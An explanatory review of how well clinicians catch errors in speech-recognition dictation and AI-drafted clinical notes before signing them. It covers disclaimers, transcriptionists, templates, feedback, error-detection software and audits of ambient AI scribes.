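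The American College of Radiology's *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings* calls the final report the definitive documentation of an examination and says it "should be proofread". The Canadian Association of Radiologists' *CAR Standard for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings* (2025) tells radiologists to look for typographical errors, "accidentally deleted words" and conflicting statements. It makes sense to mention deleted words specifically, because they were the most common errors in the signed notes Zhou studied and are easy to overlook.

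A physician who doesn't follow this guidance is not automatically negligent. The American College of Radiology states that its document does not set a legal standard of care and warns against using it in litigation. It also cites an Arizona court opinion in which a judge wrote that such guidelines are still useful in deciding what a physician owed the patient. A lawyer could therefore use the proofreading sentence as evidence, though it would not settle whether the physician was negligent. The Joint Commission labels its speech recognition bulletin as information, not an accreditation standard.

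### "Dictated but not read"

Some clinicians add a warning such as "dictated but not read" to a note instead of checking it. The Canadian Medical Protective Association, which defends physicians in legal disputes, explains in *Dictated but not read* (2016) that clinicians use the phrase to get a document into the chart without delay and to tell readers that they haven't yet reviewed it. They may review it days later or never, and if they never do, the phrase stays on the record.

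Some doctors try to protect themselves from liability for errors by adding a notice to the record. A question printed in *Is 'SBNR' code a red flag for malpractice?* describes doctors who sign records and add "SBNR", for "signed but not read". They insisted that this let them get through their paperwork while protecting them from liability for any mistakes. Other physicians put a disclaimer on every dictated note. One example, quoted by the health law firm Horty Springer, warns that the software often makes errors and asks the reader to "disregard" them.

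Lawyers and insurers advise against using disclaimers about dictation errors. The law firm Horty Springer quotes a Medicare contractor, WPS GHA, which told physicians that such disclaimers "do not remove that responsibility" for the record and that physicians should verify a note before signing it. The firm says a disclaimer probably increases the risk of liability, because an injured patient can argue that the physician was too busy to check or didn't care. In AAPC's *Beware of Damaging Disclaimers*, Jeffery Woods of the insurer SVMIC gives similar advice, and Beaumont, a hospital system, has told its physicians that a dictation disclaimer gives them no legal protection. *Why Disclaimers Don't Belong in Patient Charts* (2026) adds that a disclaimer can give insurers a reason to deny a claim for payment, since it is effectively an admission that nobody verified the record.

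The advice is consistent, but it is mostly prediction. Neither Horty Springer nor CMPA cites a court case in which a disclaimer decided the outcome. Horty Springer's statement that plaintiffs' lawyers "loved" the idea comes from a post on an internet message board.

CMPA analyzes liability more carefully. Under Canadian law, the patient would have to show that the error breached the standard of care. If the physician knew that colleagues would rely on the unread note, a court could expect either an error-free dictation or a prompt review, and would be unlikely to accept administrative convenience as an excuse for delay. A transcriptionist who made the mistake would probably share the blame, but front-end SR involves no transcriptionist. A physician who relied on a report that she knew its author hadn't read might also share the blame. Marking a note as unread can therefore expose its reader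 to liability without releasing its author.

A "dictated but not read" warning on a temporary document can help protect the patient, because it gives the next clinician a reason to doubt the text. CMPA advises that clinician to contact the author if an error could have serious consequences. A disclaimer on every note gives no reason to doubt any particular one. The Joint Commission quotes a disclaimer with the instruction to "recognize, using context, where substitutions have occurred". Readers may spot "facial Miami" from context, but context offers little help with a wrong but plausible drug name or a missing "no".

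Patient Safety Solutions points out that a correction may also come too late, because someone may already have acted on the original text. CMPA therefore tells physicians who find an error to notify any practitioner who is likely to have relied on the original, as well as to add a signed and dated correction that leaves the original visible.

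## What reduces the errors left at signature?

A department can have another reader, such as a transcriptionist, check the draft before it is signed, replace free dictation with templates, show clinicians the errors they have signed, or run software that flags suspicious text. Only transcriptionists and carefully built templates have good evidence of reducing meaning-changing errors in signed documents. Feedback seems to lower the overall error rate, but the published results do not show whether serious errors fell too. Most studies of detection software tested whether it could find errors in a set of texts, not whether clinicians who use it sign documents with fewer errors.

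### Another reader

Transcriptionists have the recording, and their job is to find errors. They removed 91% of the clinically significant errors from the back-end notes in Zhou's study. In Toronto and Cape Town, transcribed reports had serious errors at most a quarter as often as speech recognition reports.

Editing also costs money and delays the notes. According to Zhou, edited back-end notes took an average of 3 hours and 37 minutes to come back, and the slowest took almost 39 hours. Such a delay hardly matters for a routine clinic letter but could matter a great deal for an emergency scan.

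The financial cost is less clear. Du Toit and colleagues write that the limited data available suggest SR reports cost more overall than transcribed ones. The clinician's time may explain this. Strahan and Schneider-Kolsky timed one radiologist, who completed 13.3 reports an hour with a transcriptionist and 8.6 with SR, or about 4.5 and 7 minutes per report. At those speeds, transcription saves money if it costs less per report than two and a half minutes of a radiologist's time. One radiologist's speed is too little evidence to base a budget on, but it shows why dropping transcriptionists may not save money.

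Review by a second physician costs more, and the evidence for it is weaker. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, a review, describes a test by Gertz and colleagues in which radiologists looked for planted errors in 200 reports. Senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors, and less senior ones caught 80.0%. The fastest reader took 25.1 seconds and cost $0.42 per report. People told to look for errors probably find more than they would in ordinary work. At the hospital in Kunming that Wang and colleagues studied, 4.6% of reports still had an error after a senior radiologist's routine review.

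If a department can have a second reader check only some reports, CT and MRI reports are the obvious choice. In Basel, Vosshenrich and colleagues found that staff radiologists changed an average of 6.4 words in trainees' CT reports and 6.7 in MRI reports, but only 0.2 in X-ray reports. Some of those changes were stylistic or involved new findings.

### Templates and structured reports

A template supplies text that the radiologist would otherwise dictate. It might already contain "The appendix is normal", so she dictates a finding for the appendix only if it is abnormal. A structured report adds fixed headings and fields for each organ. The software has fewer words to misrecognize, but the radiologist can forget to delete a sentence that no longer applies, so a report could describe the appendix as inflamed in one line and normal in the next.

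In 2012, Hawkins and colleagues at Cincinnati Children's Hospital found that prefilled templates alone changed neither the error rate nor the dictation time, according to the systematic review *Structured reporting in radiology*. The hospital then introduced 228 structured templates across the department. *Creation and Implementation of Department-Wide Structured Reports* (Hawkins, Hall and colleagues, 2014) checked 644 of the new reports against their audio recordings and compared them with reports from the earlier study. The hospital used the same version of the speech recognition software in both periods.

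| Reports with at least one | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Error other than grammar | 33% | 26% |
| Omission that changed the meaning | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| Leftover template text that contradicted the dictation | 3.9% | 0.8% |

All three falls were statistically significant. The fall in omissions is especially useful because missing words are hard to notice on the page, and the auditors had the audio to find them. The numbers are small, however. AuntMinnie's *Structured radiology reports reduce error rate* gives the earlier sample as 311 reports, so the percentages correspond to 11 reports with a meaning-changing omission before and 8 in the larger sample after. For leftover text, the counts are 12 before and 5 after.

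According to AuntMinnie, the department was already using simpler templates at the time of the earlier reports. The study therefore shows that well-made templates do better than simpler ones, but it doesn't show how much either improves on free dictation. Template text can also be left in a report by mistake, which cannot happen with free dictation.

AuntMinnie reports that 37% of the structured reports still had some error, though about half of the errors were minor slips in grammar or punctuation. The article also reports that nonsense errors rose from 0.05 to 0.4 per report, while non-grammatical errors overall fell by 16%. These figures are hard to reconcile, because the kinds of error that became rarer had originally affected fewer than 8% of reports. One of the figures is probably a misprint.

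In Basel, structured reports needed 0.2 changes to the findings section per report, compared with 2.0 for prose reports. But Vosshenrich and colleagues found that structure had no effect on the two most common problems, confusion of left with right and of "one" with "none". A template removes much of the surrounding text, but the radiologist still has to supply the words involved in these errors, which give the side and say whether a finding is present. Some of the tenfold difference may come from the types of scan for which the department used structured reports.

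The Cincinnati templates took 18 months and many people to write. Templates can also move work from one person to another. In *Impact of Structured Reporting of Lower Extremity CT Angiography on Report Quality*, a study of CT scans of the leg arteries, supervisors spent 6.2 minutes reviewing a structured report and 10.6 minutes reviewing a conventional one. Trainees took slightly longer to write the structured reports, and the combined time was almost identical, at 36.6 and 36.4 minutes.

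### Telling clinicians about their errors

Feedback could help by correcting a clinician's belief that she makes few errors and by showing her which errors to look for.

The longest programme was the Mayo Clinic's monthly proofreading audit. Ringler and colleagues suggest that its regular feedback may have reduced errors. They report a 4.3% fall over 40 months, but don't make clear whether this is in percentage points (from roughly 12% to 7.5%) or relative (from about 9.9% to 9.5%). The smaller fall would hardly justify the effort. They give the fall only for errors overall, not for material ones.

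The fall was statistically significant, but the study had no control group, so changes in software or staff could have caused it. A microphone upgrade probably did not cause it, since the team found no significant change in errors afterwards (P = .06). The programme's 13 transcriptionists together read about 5,350 reports a month, or about 410 each.

Diagnostic Imaging's *Peer review impacts voice recognition errors* describes a faster improvement at a department that held formal review meetings. Its average quality score rose from 86% at baseline to 92% after the first meeting, and was 94% at the next two, which were held every other month. Most of the gain came by the first meeting, which would fit if the meetings worked mainly by surprising people with their own errors. The project used its own scoring scale, and the team did not collect separate data on errors that changed a report's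 meaning.

The fall from 14% to 3% in Cork happened before the department heard the audit's results, so it is not evidence that feedback reduces errors. The results prompted radiologists to ask for their own error rates and the department to start monthly meetings to discuss errors, according to AuntMinnieEurope. The audit also found that radiologists finalised two thirds of the faulty reports between 4 and 6 p.m., which the audit's leader attributed to tiredness and haste. That would be a good reason to protect time for proofreading if reports finalised in those hours were more likely than others to contain errors. The article does not show whether they were, because it does not give the share of all reports finalised then, which may also have been two thirds.

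### How software looks for suspicious words

To find real-word errors, detection software has to check whether a word fits its surroundings. Early systems used co-occurrence, how often words appear near each other in past reports. "Miami" would rarely appear near "facial", so a program could flag "There is no facial Miami" without any information about what either word means.

*Improving the Utility of Speech Recognition Through Error Detection* (Voll, Atkins and Forster, 2008) described a statistical detector that found up to 96% of errors "in some cases". That figure is the detector's recall, the share of real errors that it flags. A program that flagged every word would have 100% recall, so judging a detector also requires its precision, the share of its flags that are right.

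In Zhou's AHRQ project, the team trained language models on 137,247 office notes to estimate how likely each run of four words was, and flagged whole sentences that contained unlikely runs. The best model had a recall of 93% and a precision of 72%. A neural network had the same recall but a precision of 66%.

These models use only nearby words, so they are unlikely to detect the error in "She is on lasix" when the note is about a patient who takes lithium. For such errors, the team tried topic models, which estimate how likely a word is given all the other words in the document. The best topic model had 23% recall and 26% precision. The software performed worst on the errors that human readers also find hardest to detect.

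Later systems learned from errors that researchers had deliberately introduced. Zech, Forde and colleagues, in *Detecting insertion, substitution, and deletion errors in radiology reports*, used a sequence-to-sequence model, a neural network that turns one string of words into another. Chaudhari, Liu and Chen (2022), in *Application of a Domain-specific BERT for Detection of Speech Recognition Errors*, started from BERT, a language model that predicts missing words from the words on both sides. They trained it on 114,008 radiology reports, then introduced errors into the reports' conclusions and trained it to detect them.

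To make the planted errors realistic, the team copied the error rate and mix from Zhou's audit, but it seems to have swapped two of the figures. It lists 34.7% of the planted errors as insertions and 27.0% as deletions, the reverse of the shares in Zhou's drafts. Unless the mistake is only in the text, the model was trained on too few missing words. Missing words made up 19 of the 34 errors in the signed reports on which the team later tested it.

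### Most flags in a signed note would be wrong

A precision of 72% sounds tolerable, but it depends on how common errors are in the test. Of the 598 sentences in the AHRQ test, 293 had an error and 305 did not. The number of false alarms follows by arithmetic:

- Faulty sentences flagged: 0.93 × 293 ≈ 272
- All sentences flagged: 272 / 0.72 ≈ 378
- Correct sentences flagged: 378 − 272 = 106
- Share of correct sentences flagged: 106 / 305 ≈ 35%

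Real signed notes contain far fewer errors. The test sentences averaged 17.5 words, counting numbers and punctuation marks, so a 507-word dictation would have about 29 sentences. Zhou's signed notes averaged 1.5 errors. If each error were in a different sentence, the detector would flag 93% of the 1.5 faulty sentences, or about 1.4, and 35% of the 27.5 correct ones, or about 9.6. The physician would see about 11 flags, and one or two would be right. In a note without errors, she would see about ten false flags.

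Nobody has measured this. The calculation assumes that the detector does as well on errors that survived review as on those in the test, which is probably optimistic. Errors that survive review are more likely to read well, so software that looks for unlikely wording should miss more of them.

A detector whose flags are usually wrong could still save time. Reading the 11 flagged sentences, which make up less than two fifths of the note, takes about 48 seconds, compared with just over two minutes for the whole text. A physician who would otherwise have read nothing might catch a serious error, but one who would have read everything might now check only the flags. A physician who has dismissed ten false alarms in a row may also stop looking at the flags. Zhou's report warns that false positives could add to alert fatigue, already a serious problem in electronic records. For half the flags in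 an average signed note to mark real errors, the detector would have to flag only about 5% of correct sentences, rather than 35%.

Chaudhari and colleagues tested their BERT model on text that radiologists had signed. A medical trainee read 1,762 usable sentences from the conclusions of reports and found errors in 34. The model flagged 28 of these (82%), along with 207 of the 1,728 correct sentences (12%), so about one in eight of its 235 flags was right. The paper's summary gives a specificity of 99%, meaning that the model flagged 1% of correct text, but that figure probably counts words, not sentences.

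Conclusions in that hospital's reports averaged 3.5 sentences. A radiologist who signed 100 reports a day would see about 47 flags, and five or six would be correct. That may be bearable, but the 47 flags cover only the conclusions. The trainee also had only the text, so the count of 34 probably excludes errors that left a plausible sentence.

The team then collected 92 faulty sentences as they appeared on radiologists' screens during dictation, and the model detected 69 of them (75%). Ten were grammatically and medically correct, so nobody could have identified the error without the images or the rest of the report. When a separate model suggested corrections for planted errors, its first suggestion was right 45.6% of the time, so such software should not change the text on its own.

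### Large language models on planted and real errors

Large language models can process a whole report, so they can in principle detect a contradiction between its findings and its conclusion. Many of the tests since 2024 used planted errors. In the test by Gertz and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4 caught 82.7% of the errors, fewer than the senior radiologists, but it took 3.5 seconds and cost $0.03 per report.

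Planted errors are convenient because researchers know where they are, but they are usually in far too many of the reports to test for false alarms. *Large language models for error detection in radiology reports* compares commercial and open models on 100 reports with a total of 397 planted errors and 20 reports with none. A single false alarm among those 20 would change the false-alarm rate by five percentage points. Planted errors also differ from errors in signed reports because no clinician has had the chance to catch them before signing.

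*GPT-4 for Detection of Speech Recognition Errors in Radiology Reports* (Schmidt, Seah and colleagues, 2025) examined errors from real dictation. According to a summary by Pan and colleagues, GPT-4 found all of the clinically significant errors, with a precision of 76.9%, and 94.7% of the other errors, with a precision of 93.9%.

The strongest detection result on errors left after review comes from Kunming. Two senior radiologists had marked 4,431 faulty reports among 95,582, without seeing any software's output. Wang and colleagues then ran Qwen3, a language model from Alibaba, on the same reports. It flagged 99% of the faulty ones, and 90% of its flags were right. That is roughly 490 false alarms in 91,151 correct reports, or about 0.5%. Per 1,000 reports, a department would see about 51 flags, of which 46 would be right.

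If this holds elsewhere, false alarms are no longer the main obstacle, but the result is surprisingly good. Before they settled their differences, the two radiologists agreed only moderately well on which reports had errors (a kappa of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and the model matched their final verdict more closely than that. At a second hospital, the model's balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on faulty and correct reports, was 0.94, which is lower than in Kunming. The team also chose Qwen3 over four other models because it did best on 10,000 reports from the main hospital, which would favour it slightly there.

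The radiologists who set the standard had only the text, so the 99% figure leaves out errors that read naturally. The reports also may not have been dictated.

Other results are less encouraging. Akinci D’Antonoli, Adams and colleagues (2026) tested two models without giving them examples first, and both failed to detect clinically relevant errors (*GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors*). *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models* reports a better result with more preparation. The researchers gave the model examples, told it to check one sentence at a time, and forbade it to change the report. They refined these instructions on 100 reports from the test set, so the scores may be too high unless they left those reports out of the final test.

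The table compares the detectors. The false-alarm figures for Zhou's and Wang's detectors are calculated from published results.

| Detector | Text tested | Caught | False alarms | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-word language model | Dictated notes, errors in half the sentences | 93% of faulty sentences | 35% of correct sentences | Zhou |
| BERT | Signed conclusions, real errors | 82% of faulty sentences | 12% of correct sentences | Chaudhari and colleagues |
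| GPT-4 | 200 reports, planted errors | 82.7% of errors | Not given | *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* |
| GPT-4 | Dictated reports, real errors | 100% of clinically significant errors | 23% of those flags | Schmidt and colleagues |
| Qwen3 | 95,582 reviewed reports, real errors | 99% of faulty reports | 0.5% of correct reports | Wang and colleagues |

Access to the images might help a checker catch reports that confuse left and right. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a commercial tool that flagged 898 reports for this error, and 64% of those flags were wrong. Kathait and colleagues then tried a generative system called ATARI on the same problem. It was right 97.4% of the time from the text alone and 98.3% when it could also check the images. The gain is small, but a text-only checker cannot detect the error in a report that names the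 same wrong side throughout.

None of these tests measured what clinicians did with the flags. A radiologist might correct the flagged error, ignore the flag, or proofread less because she trusts the software. Only a count of errors in signed reports would show the net effect.

### A detector in daily use

Pan and colleagues came closest to such a count. In July 2023, their hospital in Wuhan connected RadCLARE, an error detector based on BERT, to its reporting system. When a radiologist submits a report, the tool checks it within seconds and warns the radiologist if it finds a problem. It combines a language model with rules about which terms belong together. The model can detect that "left lung business" should read "left upper lobe", since the Chinese words for "business" and "upper lobe" sound alike. The rules can flag a mention of a prostate in a woman's report.

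In the year before the intervention, 4.19% of 571,264 reports had what the paper calls a semantic error, a category that includes spelling mistakes. In the 16 months after, 0.85% of 873,030 reports did. Wrong-side errors fell from 6.4 to 2.4 per 10,000 reports, and wrong-unit errors fell from 2.0 to 0.6. The paper did not grade errors by clinical significance, and these two types are the closest it comes to measuring clinically significant errors.

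The drop is large, but the tool apparently also counted the errors used to measure it. The paper does not explain who counted the errors in 1.4 million reports, and the team writes that it lacked the resources to review them all by hand. Radiologists could see and fix whatever the tool flagged. If the same tool then counted the errors, the rate would fall even if the errors it cannot detect stayed as common as before. In a test against experts, it missed 69 of 506 errors.

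The experts found far more errors in that test than the earlier figure of 4.19% would suggest. RadCLARE also wrongly flagged 58 of the 1,000 test reports, which is at least 5.8% of the correct reports. At that rate, false alarms alone would have pushed the earlier figure above 4.19%, so the published rates may leave out many of the tool's flags.

A less serious discrepancy is that the paper lists 7,614 spelling mistakes after the tool's introduction but only 7,408 errors in total. Both figures can be right if the total counts reports with errors and the spelling figure counts individual mistakes.

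The study had no control group, and some of the improvement may have come from feedback. Several radiologists told the team that the warnings had made them more careful. That would be a benefit, but a cheaper programme might achieve it too.

It is also unclear whether the result applies to speech recognition, because the paper never mentions dictation. Mix-ups between words that sound alike could come from dictation or from typing, since many people type Chinese by entering the sound of a word and choosing from a list. Pan and colleagues plan randomised trials. To settle whether the tool reduces retained errors, those trials would need people who had not seen its warnings to count the errors in both groups.

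## What do the audits teach about reviewing AI-written drafts?

An ambient scribe records a consultation, transcribes it and uses a language model to draft the note. Other systems draft radiology reports from the images. A clinician still reviews and signs the draft, as with dictation, but the older audits do not apply directly. They examined text that physicians had composed and dictated, which an auditor with the recording could check word for word. When a model composes the text, it can add a statement that has no basis in the visit or leave out one that mattered, and the draft still reads smoothly.

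Take an invented consultation. A patient has had a cough for two weeks. She takes Losec, a drug for heartburn, and mentions that she gets breathless on the stairs. The physician looks at her throat but does not listen to her chest. The scribe produces this draft:

> Two-week history of cough. Takes Lasix. Throat normal. Chest clear on auscultation. Review in two weeks.

| Error | Reader with the text alone | Physician who signs | Auditor with the audio |
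|---|---|---|---|
| "Lasix" for "Losec" (speech recognition error) | Misses it | Finds it if she remembers the drug or checks the medication list | Finds it |
| "Chest clear on auscultation" (fabricated finding) | Misses it | Finds it if she remembers that she didn't listen to the chest | Suspects it but can't confirm it |
| No mention of breathlessness (omitted symptom) | Misses it | Finds it only if she recalls the symptom unprompted | Finds it but must decide whether it belonged in the note |

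The audio can't confirm that an examination finding was fabricated, because a physician can listen to a chest without saying anything. Telephone calls are an exception, since they can't include a physical examination. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited three commercial scribes and found that two had written up examinations for telephone consultations. On one call, the clinician said that an examination wasn't possible, but the draft still had a physical examination section describing the patient's rash.

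If a physician leaves a patient's breathlessness out of her dictation, an auditor who compares the note with the dictation counts no error. To find omissions in an AI draft written from a recording of the whole visit, somebody has to decide which of the things said the note needed. The auditor also can't calculate a word-level error rate for the draft, because no reference transcript of the note exists.

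### When a misheard word becomes a sentence

Ambient scribes still depend on speech recognition, and the language model can make speech recognition errors harder to spot. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes an example from a cardiology clinic that used a scribe in Dutch. The patient's drug was nebivolol, a beta blocker, but the draft contained a sentence meaning "patient reports no fun". A physician would probably notice that sentence, but might delete it as nonsense without realising that it had replaced a drug. Other substitutions are more plausible in context. In one of Fox's consultations, Cetraben, a skin cream, became cetirizine, an antihistamine tablet.

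A scribe can also recognise every word and still misrepresent the conversation. Clinicians interviewed for *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* described drafts that attributed one speaker's words to another, including one that recorded a spouse's transplant as the patient's. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, a review of how scribes work, warns that a draft may keep a statement that the speaker later corrected. Fox and colleagues found this error in a consultation where the clinician proposed a thumb splint, then immediately switched to a wrist brace. Two products recorded that the thumb splint had been fitted.

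Better speech recognition alone would not eliminate errors in AI-written drafts. One of the three products in Fox's audit received written transcripts instead of audio, so it could not make recognition errors, yet 21.3% of its notes had at least one verified failure. The two products that used audio had failures in 40.4% and 42.3% of notes. The products also differ in other ways, so the gap does not measure the effect of recognition errors.

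In some radiology reports, the radiologist dictates the findings and a language model drafts the impression. Suppose she dictates "No fracture" and the speech recognition software drops the "No". If she then dictated "Normal study" as the impression, the contradiction might alert a reader. But a language model working from the faulty findings would probably write "Fracture", so the two sections would agree. No study of live reporting appears to have counted errors in signed reports made this way. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* points out that success in experiments with planted errors is not evidence of fewer errors in live reporting, so those experiments don't substitute for such a study.

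### What happens after the clinician signs

No published audit appears to have counted the errors that remain in ambient scribe notes after clinicians sign them. In *AI Scribe Safety*, an August 2026 letter to a medical informatics journal, Sorin and Klang were still asking researchers to follow errors from the visit through the draft and the signed note into later records.

The closest thing to an audit of signed AI-drafted documents is a radiology study, *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025). It examined a model that drafts X-ray reports, which radiologists could edit and sign, at Northwestern Medicine, a 12-hospital system in the Chicago area. Other radiologists read the images for 800 final reports, half made with the model and half from before its introduction, and rated each report without knowing whether AI had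 drafted it. The four-point scale separated errors in critical findings, which would change the patient's immediate care, from less serious ones.

The reviewers' ratings of clinical accuracy did not differ significantly between the two groups (P = .41), and neither did the types of error they identified. The study did not report the percentage of reports with an error, so it gives no retained error rate to compare with those from dictation. It does offer a direct comparison with dictation, because all the radiologists dictated their reports, using their own templates, before the model was introduced (Huang 2025, supplement).

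The result is encouraging but does not rule out a real difference. Agreement among the reviewers was only fair, which makes a small change in accuracy hard to detect. The team did not assign reports to the model at random, and several of its members have patents or patent applications. The team also counted addenda that corrected errors, and found 17 in 11,980 reports made with the model and 16 in 11,980 made without it. With so few addenda, the true rate with the model could be anywhere from about half to twice the rate without it. Addenda also depend on somebody noticing the error. If these radiologists made wording errors in 3% to 4% of X-ray reports, as the Mayo Clinic figures imply its radiologists did, addenda would have corrected only about one in 27.

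Akhlaghi, Freeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, had almost everything needed for an audit like Zhou's. For 248 visits to a Melbourne emergency department in June and July 2025, they collected the transcript, the scribe's draft and the final note. They counted the physicians' edits but not the errors that remained in the final notes. Physicians made 872 additions, and 722 (83%) contained information already in the transcript. Many of these additions presumably repaired omissions, though some may reflect a preference for more detail.

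Deletions were much rarer. The physicians deleted nothing from at least half of the notes, so any fabricated statement in those drafts went into the record. The study doesn't show whether those drafts contained any. Its edit counts are approximate. The drafts had 44,589 words in total, so adding 18,140 and deleting 2,274 should give 60,455, but the final notes had 54,140. One author is affiliated with the company that supplied the scribe.

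Edits show some of what signers dislike in a draft. In *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026), clinicians who replaced a passage added expressions of uncertainty more often than they removed them. Some drafts may have stated things more firmly than the clinician thought justified. But clinicians can change correct passages and leave errors in place, so edits alone don't establish whether a draft was accurate.

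### What auditors find in unedited drafts

Studies of drafts are more common, and they show what reaches the signer. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) covers 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, who tried a scribe in the summer of 2024. They assessed 356 of their own drafts, usually on the day of the visit, from memory rather than against the recording. They reported omissions in 18% of drafts, hallucinations in 11.5%, and, in 9.3%, real information that the scribe had wrongly included or attributed. In 5.3% of drafts, they found an error that could cause serious harm if uncorrected.

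Of the 960 pilot notes that had editing data, physicians left 143 (14.9%) unchanged. If serious errors were as common in these drafts as in the assessed ones, about eight of the 143 would have entered the record with a serious error. The true number may be lower, because a good draft is more likely to need no changes.

Fox and colleagues ran 142 consultations through three AI scribes. The consultations were either recorded with actors and clinicians or written for research. A language model searched the 565 resulting notes for possible errors, and two more language-model reviews tried to refute each one. At least one error survived in 31.3% of the notes. The scribes had no patient records, which would normally supply names and dates. Excluding invented identities and dates, the rate was 24.8%.

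Two clinicians checked samples of these findings and upheld 32 of 33, but they also accepted all 13 candidate errors that the language models had rejected. The check therefore can't show whether the findings were accurate or the clinicians tended to agree with whatever they were shown.

Published error rates for drafts depend on the unit counted, as they do for dictated notes. For The Record cites a test of two scribes in which 70% of drafts had at least one error, and a study in which 1.47% of sentences were hallucinated. If every note had 20 sentences, a length chosen for illustration, and hallucinations occurred at random at that rate, about 26% of notes would contain at least one. The study classed 44% of the hallucinations it found as major.

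The share of errors that are omissions also varies, from 54% to 86% in the earlier audits that Fox and colleagues review, compared with 23.1% in their own. The difference nearly disappears if we compare the share of notes that contain omissions, which was 15.4% in Fox's audit and 18% at Davis. This similarity could be a coincidence because the consultations and the reference standards differed.

### Measuring errors at signature

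In dictation, review removed most of the software's errors, so the draft's error rate was a poor predictor of the signed record's. Huang's study suggests that the same is true of generative drafts. Radiologists' changes to a typical chest report amounted to 31% of the draft's words, and for other X-rays the figure was 63%. Yet reviewers rated the signed reports about as highly as dictated ones. Some of the changes must have been stylistic, but testing the drafts alone could not have predicted those ratings.

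Physicians also differ in how much they edit drafts. At Davis, the average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% across physicians, so two departments could use the same scribe and sign notes of very different quality.

Audits of signed notes can be harder to interpret when clinicians are free to discard AI drafts. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) examined 1,570 AI drafts of replies to patients, of which clinicians used only 132. An automated checker found an average of 0.27 errors per draft in those they used and 0.69 in those they discarded. If clinicians who use AI scribes are equally selective, an audit restricted to signed AI-drafted notes would attribute to proofreading what was actually the effect of discarding worse drafts. A better audit would sample from all visits for which the scribe wrote a draft and record which drafts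 the clinician abandoned.

Some omissions, such as failing to advise urgent care, were slightly more common in the messages that clinicians used. The largest difference was 1.1 percentage points, or one or two messages out of 132. This is consistent with people choosing drafts by what they can see on the page, but the difference is far too small to establish that they do.

### Keeping the recording

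Auditors who reviewed dictated notes without the audio missed errors that left a plausible sentence. Auditors of generative drafts have even more reason to check the source, because the text usually shows no sign that a statement was fabricated or omitted. The source must be the original audio, not just the scribe's transcript. If the software transcribed "Losec" as "Lasix", the transcript and the note would both contain "Lasix", and an auditor with only those two documents would find no error.

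Drafts from interpreted visits need more careful review. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, which used simulated visits, one scribe carried 11 of 20 interpreter errors into the note and another carried 12. Of the ten errors in which the interpreter misrendered the patient's words, the first scribe carried over eight and the second all ten. An auditor who understood only the clinician's language would take most of these notes as accurate.

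Hospitals can't assume that vendors keep the records needed for an audit. *Using ambient AI in clinical consultations* reports that no common standard governs how commercial scribes handle audio, transcripts and notes, and argues for records that show who spoke and when. An auditor would also need the original draft to tell whether the model or the physician introduced an error.

Privacy may limit how far this lesson applies to consultation recordings. A dictation contains one physician's voice, while a consultation recording contains the patient's account and sometimes other people's. In one case from the interviews about editing, a nurse came into the room to talk about another patient, and the draft included the chemotherapy orders they discussed. With consent, a hospital could keep full recordings of a random sample of visits and delete the rest. Radiology departments have an easier task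 because they already keep the images.

Even a perfect audio recording will not show whether a physician listened to a patient's chest without mentioning it. To check examination findings, an auditor has to ask the physician soon after the visit or have an observer in the room.

### What signers can and cannot tell an auditor

Radiologists in Michigan apparently underestimated how many misleading reports their department signed, so asking users how accurate their notes are would be an unwise way to measure an AI scribe's safety. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025) analysed survey responses from 279 physicians. Some praised notes that needed little editing, while others described fabricated diagnoses and examination findings. These responses can support either a favourable or an alarming account, but they don't provide an error rate. *Cross-model disagreement as a reference-free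 signal for prioritizing human review* reports that clinicians in a large randomised trial described significant inaccuracies as "occasional", which isn't a rate either.

Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's study in which clinicians working unaided found errors in 6.2% of AI notes and an automated reviewer found them in 24.4%. The vendor deliberately chose two methods of different sensitivity, and the automated reviewer may have flagged wording that a clinician would reasonably accept, so these figures do not show that the clinicians missed three quarters of the errors.

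The signer's judgement matters more for AI-written drafts than for dictation. The Davis physicians were asked whether the draft lacked anything they would have included. Nobody else can answer that with the same authority, and the physician may be the only person who knows that she never examined the chest. Auditors should therefore ask signers about particular statements in particular notes, but not accept their impression of the overall error rate. They should ask soon, because a physician who has forgotten that the patient was breathless will not report that the draft left it out.

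### Counting serious errors separately

Audits of AI drafts should also count serious errors separately. The Davis physicians gave less than full marks to 32% of drafts, but thought only 5.3% had an error that could cause serious harm. A hospital might reject a useful tool if it knew only the 32% figure, or overlook the dangerous drafts if it knew only the average quality score.

Severity ratings transfer less easily between studies. Physicians at Davis rated 23 of 142 errors (16%) as serious, while 476 of 617 (77%) were critical under a clinical rubric in Fox's study. Fox's team had already filtered out the errors that seemed unimportant, so the higher share does not mean that the scribes in that study made worse mistakes. Even within Fox's study, two measures of importance gave different results. Of 44 findings about invented dates, the reviewing models rated two as highly important, but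 12 were critical under the rubric.

Deciding what counts as an error can matter just as much. Fox and colleagues gave one model the same candidate errors twice, changing only the instruction about how strictly to judge them. The model confirmed 9.3% under the strict instruction and 79.0% under the lenient one. The share of sampled notes with a verified failure ranged from 28% to 97%, depending on the standard. An audit that reports serious errors separately still has to publish its definitions of both an error and a serious error.

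Audits of generative drafts also need to count fabrications and omissions separately, because the two call for different remedies. In Fox's study, a draft about a patient with chest pain included a fabricated aspirin allergy, which a reader who knows the patient could question. To repair an omission, the reader must first remember that something is missing.

### Warnings

Some physicians in Zhou's study signed notes that still contained the transcriptionist's question marks, so a visible warning doesn't guarantee a correction. No study of ambient scribes appears to have measured how often signers act on a warning about a particular statement. The case for applying this lesson to AI-written drafts therefore rests mostly on the older evidence from dictation, and on the fact that the same busy people sign both.

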